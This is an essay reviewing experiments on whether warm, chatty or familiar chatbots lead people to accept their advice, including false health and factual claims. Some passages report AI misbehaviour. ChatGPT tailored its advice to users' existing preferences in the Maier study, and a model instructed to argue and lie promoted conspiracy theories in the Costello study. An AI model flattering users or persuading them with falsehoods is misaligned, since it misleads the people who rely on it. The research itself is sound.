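In August 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants, who also answered eight difficult questions with help from an invented system called Theta. One question was whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. The companion video again led people to attribute more mental capacities to language models, but it did not significantly affect how often they gave the same answer as Theta (76.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.8 per cent after no video). Participants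 agreed with about four in five of Theta's wrong answers, probably because many of the questions had wrong answers that seemed obvious.

Participants who attributed more cognitive capacities to language models agreed with Theta more often, but attributing emotional capacities to them had no detectable relationship with agreement. The companion video raised cognitive ratings, which could have increased agreement indirectly, but the relationship between these ratings and agreement was weak. Even if it was causal, a half-point rise in cognitive ratings would have increased agreement by only about one and a half percentage points, which the experiment could easily have missed.

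Everyone agreed less often with answers that contradicted themselves, but the difference was especially large among those who had watched the machine video, who agreed with 57 per cent of inconsistent answers and 87 per cent of consistent ones. Thinking of a chatbot as a machine may therefore help people notice when its reasoning fails. In this experiment, noticing contradictions did not help people identify wrong answers, because Theta's self-contradictory answers were correct as often as its consistent ones.

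### Which mental states go with taking advice

*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) examined more directly how seeing a mind in a chatbot relates to following its advice. This is the general-knowledge experiment that Dohnány and colleagues cite. In July and August 2024, 410 American adults answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right about 62 per cent of the time, roughly as often as the participants themselves.

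Before or after this task, participants rated from 1 to 100 how conscious ChatGPT was and how capable it was of 20 mental states. Ten concerned intelligence, such as memory and reasoning, and ten concerned experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt. Ratings averaged 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. About 43 per cent of participants said ChatGPT clearly had no conscious experiences, and the rest allowed at least some possibility that it did.

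When the advice contradicted their first answer, participants switched 58 per cent of the time. Those who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT switched considerably more often, while those who attributed more experience to it switched slightly less often. Ratings of its consciousness had a weak negative correlation with switching (*r* = −0.10), which was too uncertain to establish a relationship. But the data were about 50 times as probable if the two were unrelated as if they were positively related.

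Participants' own statements about trust suggested the opposite, since those who thought ChatGPT was more conscious also said they trusted its advice more in general (*r* = 0.25). More frequent users of companion services such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT but followed its advice less.

Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people see knowledge and memory as signs of accuracy, but may expect an emotional machine to be volatile or biased. This explanation is plausible for a question about populations, because feelings would not help a person answer it. Feelings might seem more relevant to advice about a relationship or mental health. The researchers did not randomise what participants believed, so some other difference between people could explain the results.

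### From seeing feelings to believing claims

These experiments give reason to doubt that seeing feelings in a chatbot makes users believe what it tells them, at least for factual questions. They fit Kadambi and colleagues' finding that affective empathy did not detectably raise trust. A common worry about emotional expression assumes both that it makes users see feelings in a chatbot and that seeing those feelings makes them believe it.

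Emotional expression could still be harmful. Warm wording could affect whether users accept what a chatbot says without making them believe it has feelings, as the theory of automatic social responses predicts. Neither experiment tested this, because one showed participants only the name of a country, and the other changed what people thought about language models in general without making Theta's replies warmer.

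Emotional expression could also influence users' judgements by making a chatbot seem more capable, as warmth and cognitive empathy did in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment. Even a user who is certain that the chatbot feels nothing could read "I can see why this worries you, given what happened to your dad" and conclude that it has understood their situation, and therefore that it knows what to do in a heart attack.

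The results count most clearly against the idea that people accept a chatbot's factual claims because they mistakenly believe it has feelings. They fit better with the idea that people are pretending it has feelings, since participants who thought the system was more capable tended to be more willing to follow its advice. But a rating cannot show whether someone who calls a chatbot conscious believes it, half believes it or is playing along.

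### Whether attributing consciousness can be epistemically innocent

Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, distinguishes ten attitudes, ranging from pretence to delusion, that someone might express by saying a chatbot is conscious. For example, one user may imagine that a chatbot cares because this makes the conversation more enjoyable. Another may accept that it is conscious as a precaution, treating it considerately without judging that it has experiences. A third may sincerely believe that it is conscious, but be ready to change their mind when they learn how chatbots work.

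Peters regards these attitudes as benign, provided that people do not mislead others about them. He is more critical of companies that suggest, without believing it, that their products have feelings. Replika's makers, for instance, advertise an "empathetic friend" that "cares", but state on a help page that Replika is not sentient. Peters also considers some users' beliefs irrational because they hold them despite strong evidence against them, perhaps because they want comfort or companionship.

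An irrational belief can still be "epistemically innocent", a term Peters takes from the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti. The belief must significantly improve the person's chances of gaining knowledge, understanding or true beliefs, and a less irrational belief could not have given them this benefit. Feeling less lonely would not be enough, because it is a practical benefit. Peters concludes that some irrational attributions of consciousness may be innocent, but that people are epistemically blameworthy for many others.

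An irrational belief that a chatbot cares is harder to defend as innocent if the user could have got the same benefit by pretending. Suppose a man is too embarrassed to ask anyone about his chest pains, but asks a chatbot because he is convinced it cares about him, and learns that he should see a doctor. His belief helped him gain knowledge, but he didn't need it if he could have asked just as freely while only imagining that the chatbot cared. The defence works best for people who could not have confided in a character they knew to be imaginary.

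Innocence also applies only to the belief about the chatbot's mind, not to everything the chatbot then tells the user. If the chatbot told the man to cough through a heart attack, he would still need a separate reason to believe that advice.

### Emotional plausibility and emotional truth

Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, focus more on how companies design chatbots than on whether users are to blame. They define emotional plausibility as how emotionally fitting or human-like a chatbot's reply feels, whether or not the system understands emotion. Emotional truth is the user's continuing recognition that the system does not feel or understand, even if they find it emotionally useful. When a chatbot is emotionally plausible but the user lacks this recognition, Bhat and Long call the result "affective misinformation".

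By this definition, "I'm so sorry about your dad" could be affective misinformation for one user but not for another, whereas the advice to cough is factual misinformation for both.

Bhat and Long report that one of them gave the same ten prompts to each of six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Replika, in early 2025. Some prompts were neutral, such as a question about the weather, and others were emotional, such as "I'm feeling lonely". Affirming language was common across the chatbots. Claude, for example, replied "I'm here for you" to a prompt about loneliness. Bhat and Long accept that this exercise cannot show how such language affects users' beliefs. It relied on one person's interpretation of 60 interactions, so it is better evidence that the language was common than that it misleads anyone.

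Bhat and Long want chatbots to remind users that chatbots have no feelings, but their own account gives reason to doubt that this would be enough. They describe emotional plausibility as working below the level of reasoning, and cite school students who called ChatGPT "supportive" and "understanding" while acknowledging that it was artificial. Those students appear to have felt understood even though they already knew at least part of what the chatbot would be reminding them of.

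## Experiments on whether a warm or conversational chatbot gets false answers accepted

Several recent experiments come close to testing whether the warm reply about coughing would mislead more people than the neutral one. The most informative suggests that a warm style makes people more willing to agree with a chatbot, whether it is right or wrong.

### A health assistant that gave false advice

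Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, studied 477 people who used an AI health assistant. Participants thought they were helping to test a new product. Each picked a sample question and received a reply that was partly untrue. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, which Liao calls "ridiculous" in McVerry's article.

The Russian online newspaper Век, in *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), describes the set-up in more detail. The assistant, Aida, followed a script the researchers had prepared. Its more conversational version greeted participants, made small talk, recalled details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter, as if typing. The plainer version did none of this. The false claims stayed on screen for about eight seconds.

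Liao and Sundar combined the two styles with four checking conditions, making eight groups of about 60 people. Some participants had no way to check the information. Others saw a small icon warning that it might be wrong, although Век describes this as a checking button that did not work. A third set could press a button to check the information, and the rest had to press it before continuing.

Participants trusted the conversational version more and, according to McVerry, found its false information more credible. Liao and Sundar attribute the rise in trust to the negative machine heuristic, the quick assumption that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgements or detect emotion. People who assume this have a reason to discount a machine's advice on personal matters such as health. Small talk and a good memory weaken that reason by making the machine seem less mechanical.

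Век adds that the conversational style did not lead participants to see Aida as more accurate or objective. It seems to have raised trust by removing a reason for doubt, as Maynard would expect if people judge a source mainly by looking for something wrong with it. But whether a machine can detect emotion has no bearing on whether ginger treats cancer, so a participant who stops thinking of Aida as cold has learned nothing about the claim.

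The explanation is less certain than the effect, because the researchers randomised Aida's style but not how mechanical participants found it. In the conference version of *Chat but Verify*, which had the same number of participants, Liao and Sundar instead attributed the effect to the social presence heuristic, meaning that people respond to a machine as though someone were there. Both explanations could be right, since a machine that seems more like a person also seems less mechanical.

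All of Aida's replies contained false information, so the experiment cannot show whether the conversational style would have raised the credibility of true advice as much.

### Small talk, memory and emotion

A chatbot can be conversational without expressing emotion. If it writes "You mentioned that your father died of a heart attack", it recalls an earlier detail without presenting itself as feeling anything, whereas "I hate to think of you going through that alone" expresses an emotion. In the warm reply about coughing, "I'm so sorry about your dad" both expresses sympathy and refers back to what the user said.

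Aida's small talk may have sounded friendly, but recalling details and displaying text letter by letter are not emotional. The researchers changed all these features together, so any one of them could have produced the effect. The letter-by-letter display alone might have contributed, because Anderl and colleagues found that participants rated a conversational format as more credible even when the wording stayed the same.

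Liao and Sundar's result is therefore good evidence about chatty chatbots but only indirect evidence about emotional ones. Emotional expression may work the same way, since a reply that responds to a user's grief contradicts the assumption that machines cannot detect emotion, perhaps more forcefully than small talk does. However, Kadambi and colleagues found no detectable rise in trust when a chatbot seemed to share people's feelings. An experiment could separate the effects of chattiness and emotion by giving some people a chatbot that remembers what they said but expresses no feelings, and others one that expresses feelings but remembers nothing.

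### Who chose to check

The warning alone made almost no difference to trust. Credibility and trust fell only among participants who pressed the button. When pressing it was optional, 61 of 122 participants did.

People who choose to check may already have doubts. Suppose that half of a group distrusts Aida from the start and rates its information 3 out of 7, while the other half rates it 5. If only the doubters press the button, and it changes nobody's mind, those who checked will still give ratings two points lower than those who didn't, and the button will appear to have lowered credibility.

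Among the 61 people who chose to check, the fall in credibility may reflect both the checking and doubts they already had. The required button avoids this problem because people were randomly assigned to press it. If that group finds the information less credible than people who had no button, the difference comes from the button. Researchers can also allow for existing doubts by comparing the average rating of all 122 people who had the choice, including those who ignored it, with that of people who had no button.

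Checking and conversational style also seem to affect different beliefs. According to the conference version, checking weakened the positive machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are more accurate and objective than people. The conversational style had raised trust by making Aida seem less mechanical. A user who checks a claim could therefore lose confidence in Aida's facts but still find it pleasant company, which would be a good outcome. However, the experiment offered checks only on false information, so it cannot show whether the button would also have reassured people about true advice or made them suspicious of everything.

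Probably fewer than half of people check a chatbot's claims in daily life, where no button for doing so appears beside the claim. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Only 12 of the 63 said they had cross-checked the information, while 30 said they had followed the advice. Both rates were lower than for information from search engines, health websites, forums or social media. Some people may not have checked because they did not intend to act on the advice. The group is small, and the figures depend on people's memories of what they did.

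### An enthusiastic chatbot that was wrong half the time

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 participants each answer six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The chatbot gave both right and wrong answers, and the researchers recorded each participant's final choices. One question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot sometimes chose the malaria-carrying mosquito, which kills by spreading disease rather than by eating people.

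The researchers wrote most of the questions themselves, because current models could answer most of the questions that earlier models got wrong. They looked for questions on which online sources conflict. Each participant saw three right and three wrong answers from the chatbot, and could search the web or consult other chatbots before choosing.

About half of the participants used a warm chatbot for all six questions. To make the styles comparable, the researchers had a model rewrite each neutral answer in a warm style. The warm answers began "Amazing question!", included emojis and emotional words, and ended by offering to explore the topic further. Participants rated the warm chatbot's warmth at 5.66 out of 7 and the neutral one's at 4.78, so the experiment compared an enthusiastic chatbot with one that also seemed fairly warm. Neither chatbot had any occasion to express sympathy.

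The table shows the estimated effect of the warm style. The coefficients are changes in the logarithm of the odds, so a coefficient of 0.72 means the warm style multiplied the odds by about 2.05 (*e*^0.72).

| Outcome | Coefficient for warmth | Odds multiplied by | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the chatbot when it was wrong | 0.72 | 2.05 | .030 |
| Agreeing with the chatbot when it was right | 0.66 | 1.93 | .057 |
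| Choosing the right answer when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | 0.75 | .347 |
| Choosing the right answer overall | 0.18 | 1.20 | .225 |

The experiment gives no good reason to think that warmth affects agreement with wrong answers differently from agreement with right ones. Yazan and colleagues emphasise the first row and conclude that warmth leads people to agree with a chatbot when it is wrong, but the second row shows almost the same effect when it was right. The two coefficients differ by only 0.06, and each has a standard error of about 0.34, though only the first is significant, and both are close to the usual threshold. When the researchers analysed all the answers together, the coefficient for warmth was 0.47, which was not significant (*p* = .077).

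The evidence that warmth affects agreement at all is also modest. For wrong answers, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from almost no change in the odds of agreement to nearly four times the odds. But the researchers had predicted that warmth would increase agreement, which makes the result more convincing than if they had found it unexpectedly.

### Why agreement rose without a clear fall in accuracy

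People agreed with more of the chatbot's wrong answers but did not clearly give fewer right ones. This was possible because each question had four options, so someone could switch from another wrong answer to the chatbot's wrong answer without becoming less accurate.

The questions were also hard. Yazan and colleagues' models imply that when the chatbot was wrong, a typical user would choose the right answer only about 15 per cent of the time with the neutral chatbot and about 11 or 12 per cent with the warm one. Agreement with the chatbot's wrong answer is about 18 percentage points higher with the warm chatbot. If these estimates are roughly right, most of the extra agreement came from people who would have been wrong anyway.

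The mistake can still matter, because a user who would otherwise have knowingly guessed among several wrong answers may be more likely to act on one that a chatbot has endorsed. In an emergency, there may also be no list of options to guess from. A person who does not know what to do about chest pain might call for help if they have no advice, but start coughing if a chatbot recommends it.

### Separating judgement from readiness to agree

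Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes, which in this case means agreeing with the chatbot. *H* is the proportion of the chatbot's right answers that a user agrees with, and *F* is the proportion of its wrong answers that the user agrees with. The theory converts each proportion into a *z*-score, its position on a standard bell curve. A proportion of 50 per cent has a *z*-score of 0, 84 per cent has a score of about 1, and 16 per cent about −1.

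The user's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

A user who agrees equally often with right and wrong answers has a *d*′ of 0, however often they agree. Their readiness to agree is

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

A negative *c* means that the user leans towards agreeing, and a positive one means that they lean towards disagreeing.

Yazan and colleagues did not do this analysis, but the baseline values in their models allow a rough illustration. These values are for a participant with average trust, confidence and so on, whose first answer from the chatbot was wrong.

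| Chatbot | Agrees when it is right (*H*) | Agrees when it is wrong (*F*) | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 75% | 35% | 1.06 | −0.15 |
| Warm | 85% | 53% | 0.98 | −0.57 |

In this illustration, warmth makes the user much more likely to agree with the chatbot, whether its answers are correct or incorrect, but hardly changes their ability to tell the difference.

These figures are approximate because they combine two models that the researchers fitted separately, one for right answers and one for wrong answers, and both are uncertain. Signal detection theory also suits yes-or-no choices better than choices between four options. Participants could also look up the answers, so some who "agreed" with a right answer had probably found it elsewhere.

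Whether agreeing with a chatbot more often helps users depends on how often it is right. If the user in the illustration asked 100 questions and the chatbot answered about half of them correctly, the warm style would lead the user to accept about five more right answers and nine more wrong ones. If the chatbot answered about 90 correctly, the user would accept about nine more right answers and two more wrong ones. Warmth could therefore make users of a reliable chatbot more accurate on average.

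That average gives every mistake the same weight. Nine right answers about biodiversity would outweigh two wrong ones, but if one of the wrong answers concerned a heart attack, it could do more harm than all the right answers did good. The calculation also assumes that making the chatbot sound warmer does not change how often it is right. This was true in the experiment because the researchers fixed the answers in advance, but it may not be true when developers train a chatbot to be warm.

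### How participants checked the answers

With the participants' consent, a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. Eighty-two visited ordinary websites (not other chatbots or AI summaries) for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Whether participants visited these sites seems to have depended more on habit than on the particular question. Only 13 per cent neither sent the chatbot a message nor opened another source at any point.

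Yazan and colleagues found no significant effect of warmth on whether people checked the chatbot's answers, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule one out. For ordinary websites, the coefficient was −0.59 with a standard error of 0.88, so the warm style could have substantially discouraged checking, or encouraged it. Trust in chatbots was a much clearer predictor, and people who trusted them more visited fewer outside sources. But the researchers measured trust after the task, when the chatbot's answers and style could already have influenced it.

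People who visited more ordinary websites did not answer more accurately, even though websites were the most common way to check. The choice of questions probably explains much of this. Researchers found in 2001 that bottlenose dolphins recognise themselves in a mirror, the first animals other than primates known to do so. Many sources say Asian elephants were first, though they passed a similar test only in 2006. The chatbot gave the same wrong answer, so someone who opened a single page could find the error confirmed. Checking should work better on a claim that most good sources reject.

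Participants who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate overall, and the researchers suggest using a second AI to verify answers. But their analysis also found that individual participants were no more accurate on the questions for which they consulted more AI sources than usual. People who use several AI tools may be more careful or more skilled at searching.

### Whether people notice the warmth

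After the task, Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. Only seven of the 199 mentioned its warmth. Three counted it in the chatbot's favour and four counted it against, including one who called the chatbot "frequently incorrect despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor".

The researchers infer that warmth influenced people without their noticing, especially when other sources contradicted the chatbot and left them unsure. This is plausible, but the question is a weak test of it. People could have noticed the emojis but not thought them worth mentioning, or been reluctant to admit that a friendly tone had swayed them. Researchers could test this better by asking people directly how much the tone affected them and comparing their answers with what they did.

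The participants may also have been unusual. Most people who started the survey gave up when they learned they had to install the extension. People willing to let researchers track their browsing may be more trusting than others, which could affect how they respond to a friendly chatbot and how often they check its answers.

### Moral advice with no right answer

In *Trust Me, I’m a Chatbot*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, Oleksa (2026) found no overall effect of chatbot warmth on moral judgements. The 108 participants considered four dilemmas. In one, a hospital must give its single intensive care bed to either a 72-year-old with a 65 per cent chance of survival or a 34-year-old parent with a 45 per cent chance. Participants answered on a scale from 0 (give it to the older patient) to 100 (give it to the younger one), discussed their answer with a chatbot, and then answered again.

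The chatbot usually recommended a position 15 or 20 points from the participant's own. Oleksa measured its influence by the weight of advice, which is the proportion of this distance that the participant moved:

weight of advice = (first answer − final answer) ÷ (first answer − advice)

If a participant first answers 60, receives a recommendation of 40 and settles on 50, the weight of advice is 0.5.

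One chatbot expressed care and concern, another spoke of "we" and "us" as though it and the user were solving the problem together, and the third was formal and impersonal. Oleksa told the warm chatbot that being caring did not require it to agree with the user, and limited how far any of the chatbots could give way. This was sensible, because if the warm chatbot had abandoned its advice as soon as the user objected, the effect of warmth could not have been separated from that of sycophancy.

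Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the three groups. However, participants did not perceive the chatbots as meaningfully different in style, so the result may mean either that warmth does not influence moral judgements or that this chatbot did not seem warm. With about 36 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

Participants who had little confidence in their first answer did move further towards the warm chatbot's advice than towards the formal one's. This fits Yazan and colleagues' suggestion that warmth matters most when people are unsure, which would be worrying if true, because that is often when they ask for advice. But Oleksa found the pattern in an exploratory analysis, and comparing enough subgroups will sometimes produce a difference by chance, so the pattern needs a new experiment designed to test it.

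Even a clear effect on these dilemmas would not have shown that warmth leads people to accept false answers. Neither patient is the correct choice, so following the advice can't be judged a mistake.

### High ratings and unchanged donations

People can rate a chatbot's advice highly without acting any differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some decided without advice. The money was real, so promising more to look generous could leave a winner with less.

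Participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human advisers (by 0.92 standard deviations) and its advice as more convincing (by 0.91). Yet planned giving averaged £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. These differences were not statistically significant, and a further analysis found weak to moderate evidence that the source of advice made no difference.

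The experiment did not vary warmth, and ChatGPT differed from the human advisers in many ways. It wrote about eight times as many words and affirmed what the participant wanted to do in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for the advisers. The trust ratings might reflect its tone, its longer explanations, its agreement or all of these.

Participants also had little reason to change their minds, even if they trusted the adviser. When the advisers suggested an amount, the average was £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for the human advisers. But when the researchers asked the model for its own decision, outside a conversation, it gave the whole £97 to charity every time. In conversation, it seems to have adapted its advice to what the user already preferred.

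The study also found that people who thought an adviser agreed with them tended to see that adviser as less manipulative, whether it was a person or an AI (*r* ≈ −0.4 for both). Users may take agreement, as well as warmth, as a sign that a chatbot is honest. But this is a correlation, and an adviser who tries to change someone's mind may seem more manipulative.

### Bad advice from a likeable adviser

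A study of financial advice suggests the opposite, at least for trust. Takayanagi and colleagues (2025, cited in Yazan and colleagues) found that users trusted an extroverted AI adviser more even though its advice was objectively worse. People probably can't detect poor advice easily, since otherwise its low quality should have offset the appeal of the adviser's personality.

Extroversion is not quite the same as warmth, since an outgoing adviser can be pushy. The study also provides more evidence about trust than about whether people accept false answers. Its result contrasts with that of Reani and colleagues, who found that small talk and a friendly tone did not significantly change trust in a financial adviser. Their participants made a single decision after a simulated exchange, and may not have had enough contact with the adviser for its manner to affect their trust.

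A chatbot can also lead people to accept false claims through its arguments, without any special warmth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The model could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for arguing against it.

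Participants whose model had argued for the conspiracy theory rated it as more informative and collaborative than other participants rated theirs, and they reported more trust in AI. The experiment did not vary the model's tone, so it does not show how much more persuasive warmth would have made the model. The results suggest that people may come to like a chatbot because it has persuaded them. Researchers who find that users believe more of what a likeable chatbot tells them therefore cannot assume that the liking came first.

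## How closeness built over time affects belief

Most participants in the experiments on warm and conversational chatbots used the chatbot once, for a few minutes. Outside these experiments, many people return to the same chatbot for months and tell it about their families, work and health. Someone who has talked to a chatbot about their father every week since his funeral may take its advice on heart attacks as coming from somebody who knows them.

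*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup survey from November 2026 of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 33 per cent had used AI as a companion, 68 per cent had asked it for advice and 82 per cent had used it to look up information. The first and last figures add up to 115 per cent, so at least 15 per cent must have used AI for both companionship and information. In most countries, young people were more likely to give their AI companionship a medium rating than a high or low one. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup warns that the survey cannot show whether loneliness led them to AI.

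### How conversation builds closeness

According to social penetration theory, which Altman and Taylor set out in 1973, people grow close by telling each other about more subjects (breadth) and more personal matters (depth). They usually take turns, and each takes a small risk. For example, one person mentions a difficult year and the other responds with one of their own. These disclosures also help them judge each other's character.

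A chatbot can also exchange personal disclosures with a user. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, built a chatbot called Drew that asked people about their favourite dish and told them, "Italian is my favorite cuisine". They cite earlier studies in which people disclosed more about themselves after a chatbot had done so. Drew has never eaten anything, so its disclosure carries no risk and reveals nothing about its character, whereas the user's reply may be both true and private.

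Memory lets a chatbot refer back to what the user has disclosed, for instance by asking how yesterday's hospital appointment went. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Google DeepMind that found no sign that memory built closeness. In the trial, 992 people discussed personal relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five consecutive days. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a summary of a questionnaire they had filled in, and a third group's started afresh each day.

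Participants felt closer to the chatbot after each session, by about 0.15 points on average. Neither kind of personalisation significantly affected this increase, even though participants noticed the personalisation. Memory may have affected how much people revealed, because the number of disclosures researchers counted in their messages grew faster with the chatbot that remembered. However, participants' own ratings of how much they had disclosed did not differ between the groups.

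Akbulut and colleagues attribute the growing closeness to repeated exposure. That is likely, but every group talked to a chatbot daily, so there was no group without repeated exposure to compare them with. The analysis also left out the roughly one in ten participants who did not complete all five sessions, some of whom may have quit because they liked the chatbot less each day.

### Parasocial relationships and attachment

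A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond that feels mutual to the person who has it. For example, a viewer may feel that a television presenter is a friend, although the presenter does not know the viewer exists. A chatbot can make such a bond feel more mutual than television can, because it answers the user and asks questions. *Human-AI attachment* (2026), a theoretical paper, also defines people's bonds with AI as one-way, which assumes that a chatbot has no feelings to return.

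People can form these bonds without believing that the chatbot is a person. In *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 204 people who used ChatGPT or Replika for more than three hours a week, and interviewed 30 heavy users. They found that people formed deep attachments to chatbots but denied that the chatbots had "real" human qualities such as sentience. This is consistent with users knowingly pretending, but also with an automatic social response.

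The heavy users did not keep companionship and practical help separate. Some used Replika as a writing assistant, and some confided in ChatGPT. A user who grew close to a chatbot while talking about grief could therefore still feel close to it when asking it a medical question.

Psychologists give "attachment" a narrower meaning than Manoli and colleagues do. In classic attachment theory, an attached person wants to stay near the other, turns to them for comfort in distress, explores the world more confidently because of them, and suffers when they are apart. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo that judged 12 studies of robots and chatbots by these criteria. The studies showed that people can form meaningful connections with these systems, but not that these connections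 are true attachment or a distinct addiction.

One study surveyed students who used Replika. Ninety per cent said they were lonely, and 90 per cent felt moderate or high social support from the chatbot. This is evidence that Replika comforted them, but comfort is only part of attachment. Another part is distress at separation, which is hard to identify. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users complained that the company temporarily restored it. Those complaints may have expressed such distress, but people also complain when a company discontinues a product they merely like.

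The review does not rule out attachment to chatbots, because it was not exhaustive and the researchers had lost the detailed records of their original search. Closeness can also affect belief without amounting to attachment, since people often take advice from colleagues and neighbours they are not attached to.

### Whether people take more advice as they grow closer

Participants in the five-day trial became slightly more willing to take the chatbot's advice, by about 0.08 points per session. They also came to see it as more competent and useful. Closeness might explain their greater willingness, but so might perceived competence, which affected trust much more than warmth did in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment.

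After the last session, Akbulut and colleagues tested for overreliance. Participants had to think of alternative uses for a household item, and the AI offered suggestions, some of them impossible. Participants believed part of their bonus depended on giving plausible uses, so they had a reason to reject the impossible ones. Neither personalised group accepted significantly more impossible suggestions than the group whose chatbot started afresh. People whose chatbot had remembered them accepted more of the plausible suggestions (about half a suggestion more, *p* = .027), but this result was exploratory, and accepting a plausible suggestion is not a mistake.

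Personalisation did not detectably increase overreliance in this test. The test provides little evidence about whether closeness did, because the three groups felt equally close to their chatbots. To find out, the researchers would have needed to give the test on the first day as well as the last, or to compare the participants with people who had just started using the chatbot.

Closeness could also affect belief by changing whom people consult. At the end of the five days, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. In two of the three groups, including the one whose chatbot remembered them, comfort with asking other people had fallen. In the group whose chatbot used the questionnaire, comfort with asking friends and experts had not fallen. The trial measured only how comfortable people said they felt, but if the drop lasts and leads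 people to consult others less, they will have fewer chances to hear that a chatbot is wrong.

### Following advice weeks after a single conversation

People often act on a chatbot's advice before they have had time to grow close to it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had a representative sample of 2,302 people in the United Kingdom talk to GPT-4o once for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group.

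Even among people who described their problem as very severe, 62 per cent reported following the chatbot's advice, and more than 60 per cent followed advice that would be consequential, time-consuming or hard to reverse. The researchers had told everyone to treat the advice with caution.

Giving the chatbot access to participants' personal details and survey answers raised the proportion who followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent, a small effect that was barely statistically significant. Users might follow such advice because they feel that the chatbot knows them, or because advice that takes account of their circumstances is better. In the five-day trial, by contrast, people with personalised chatbots were at first less willing to take advice than the control group, perhaps because a chatbot that seems to know a lot about someone it has just met can feel intrusive.

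Most of the advice was sound, so these figures do not measure overreliance. A second model screened every reply and replaced any it judged harmful, and when the researchers reviewed the messages, they found only 0.09 per cent potentially harmful. The figures also depend on what people remembered and were willing to report. But they show that most people will say they acted on a chatbot's advice after 20 minutes with it. Closeness is not necessary for that, and a trial of closeness would have to show that it increases a rate that is already high.

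### When a friendly chatbot corrects itself

Sen and Lee used Drew to study what happens after a friendly chatbot gives false information. Participants chatted with Drew about their day and their tastes, then discussed nutrition or sleep, and Drew made a false claim about the topic. It said either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who cannot fall asleep should stay in bed. Participants rated their belief in the claim from 1 to 7. After more small talk, they received a correction from Drew, an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry or a web page, then rated their belief again.

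| Source of the correction | Fall in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise | Correlation between self-disclosure and fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 | 0.382 |
| Expert chatbot | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 | −0.115 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 | −0.022 |

All three corrections reduced belief by about the same amount. But participants trusted Drew significantly more, and thought it more expert, when it had corrected itself. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction was the only method that left Drew's credibility undamaged. The experiment cannot quite show this, because participants rated Drew's trustworthiness only once, at the end, so self-correction may have raised trust above its original level rather than prevented a fall.

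In their comments, some participants credited Drew with caring about the truth. One wrote that Drew's willingness to check and correct its statements "makes him appear more honest". Another thought Drew had believed the false claim but was willing to check it, and a third said that people who correct their mistakes "will always earn more of my respect". These remarks are explicitly about character, unlike a general rating of trust.

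The inference would be reasonable about a person, because admitting a mistake risks embarrassment. But the researchers had planned both Drew's mistake and its correction. They could have had Drew tell the truth and then "correct" it with a falsehood, and a participant who trusted Drew because it seemed honest would have had no protection against this.

When the correction came from another source, participants could hold Drew's friendliness against it. One said Drew had seemed credible "probably because he was so pleasant". Another thought Drew had been friendly "to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie". This participant had seen Drew as a friend but now saw it as a liar, and didn't consider that it might have no intentions.

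### Whether closeness helped people accept the correction

People who felt more connected to Drew changed their belief more, but only when Drew made the correction. Sen and Lee measured connection by how much participants liked Drew and how much they had disclosed to it. They suggest that people who had confided in Drew saw its admission of a mistake as openness in return, and so took its explanation seriously. One participant, who felt nothing for Drew and compared it to a pencil eraser, treated its correction as an unsupported claim.

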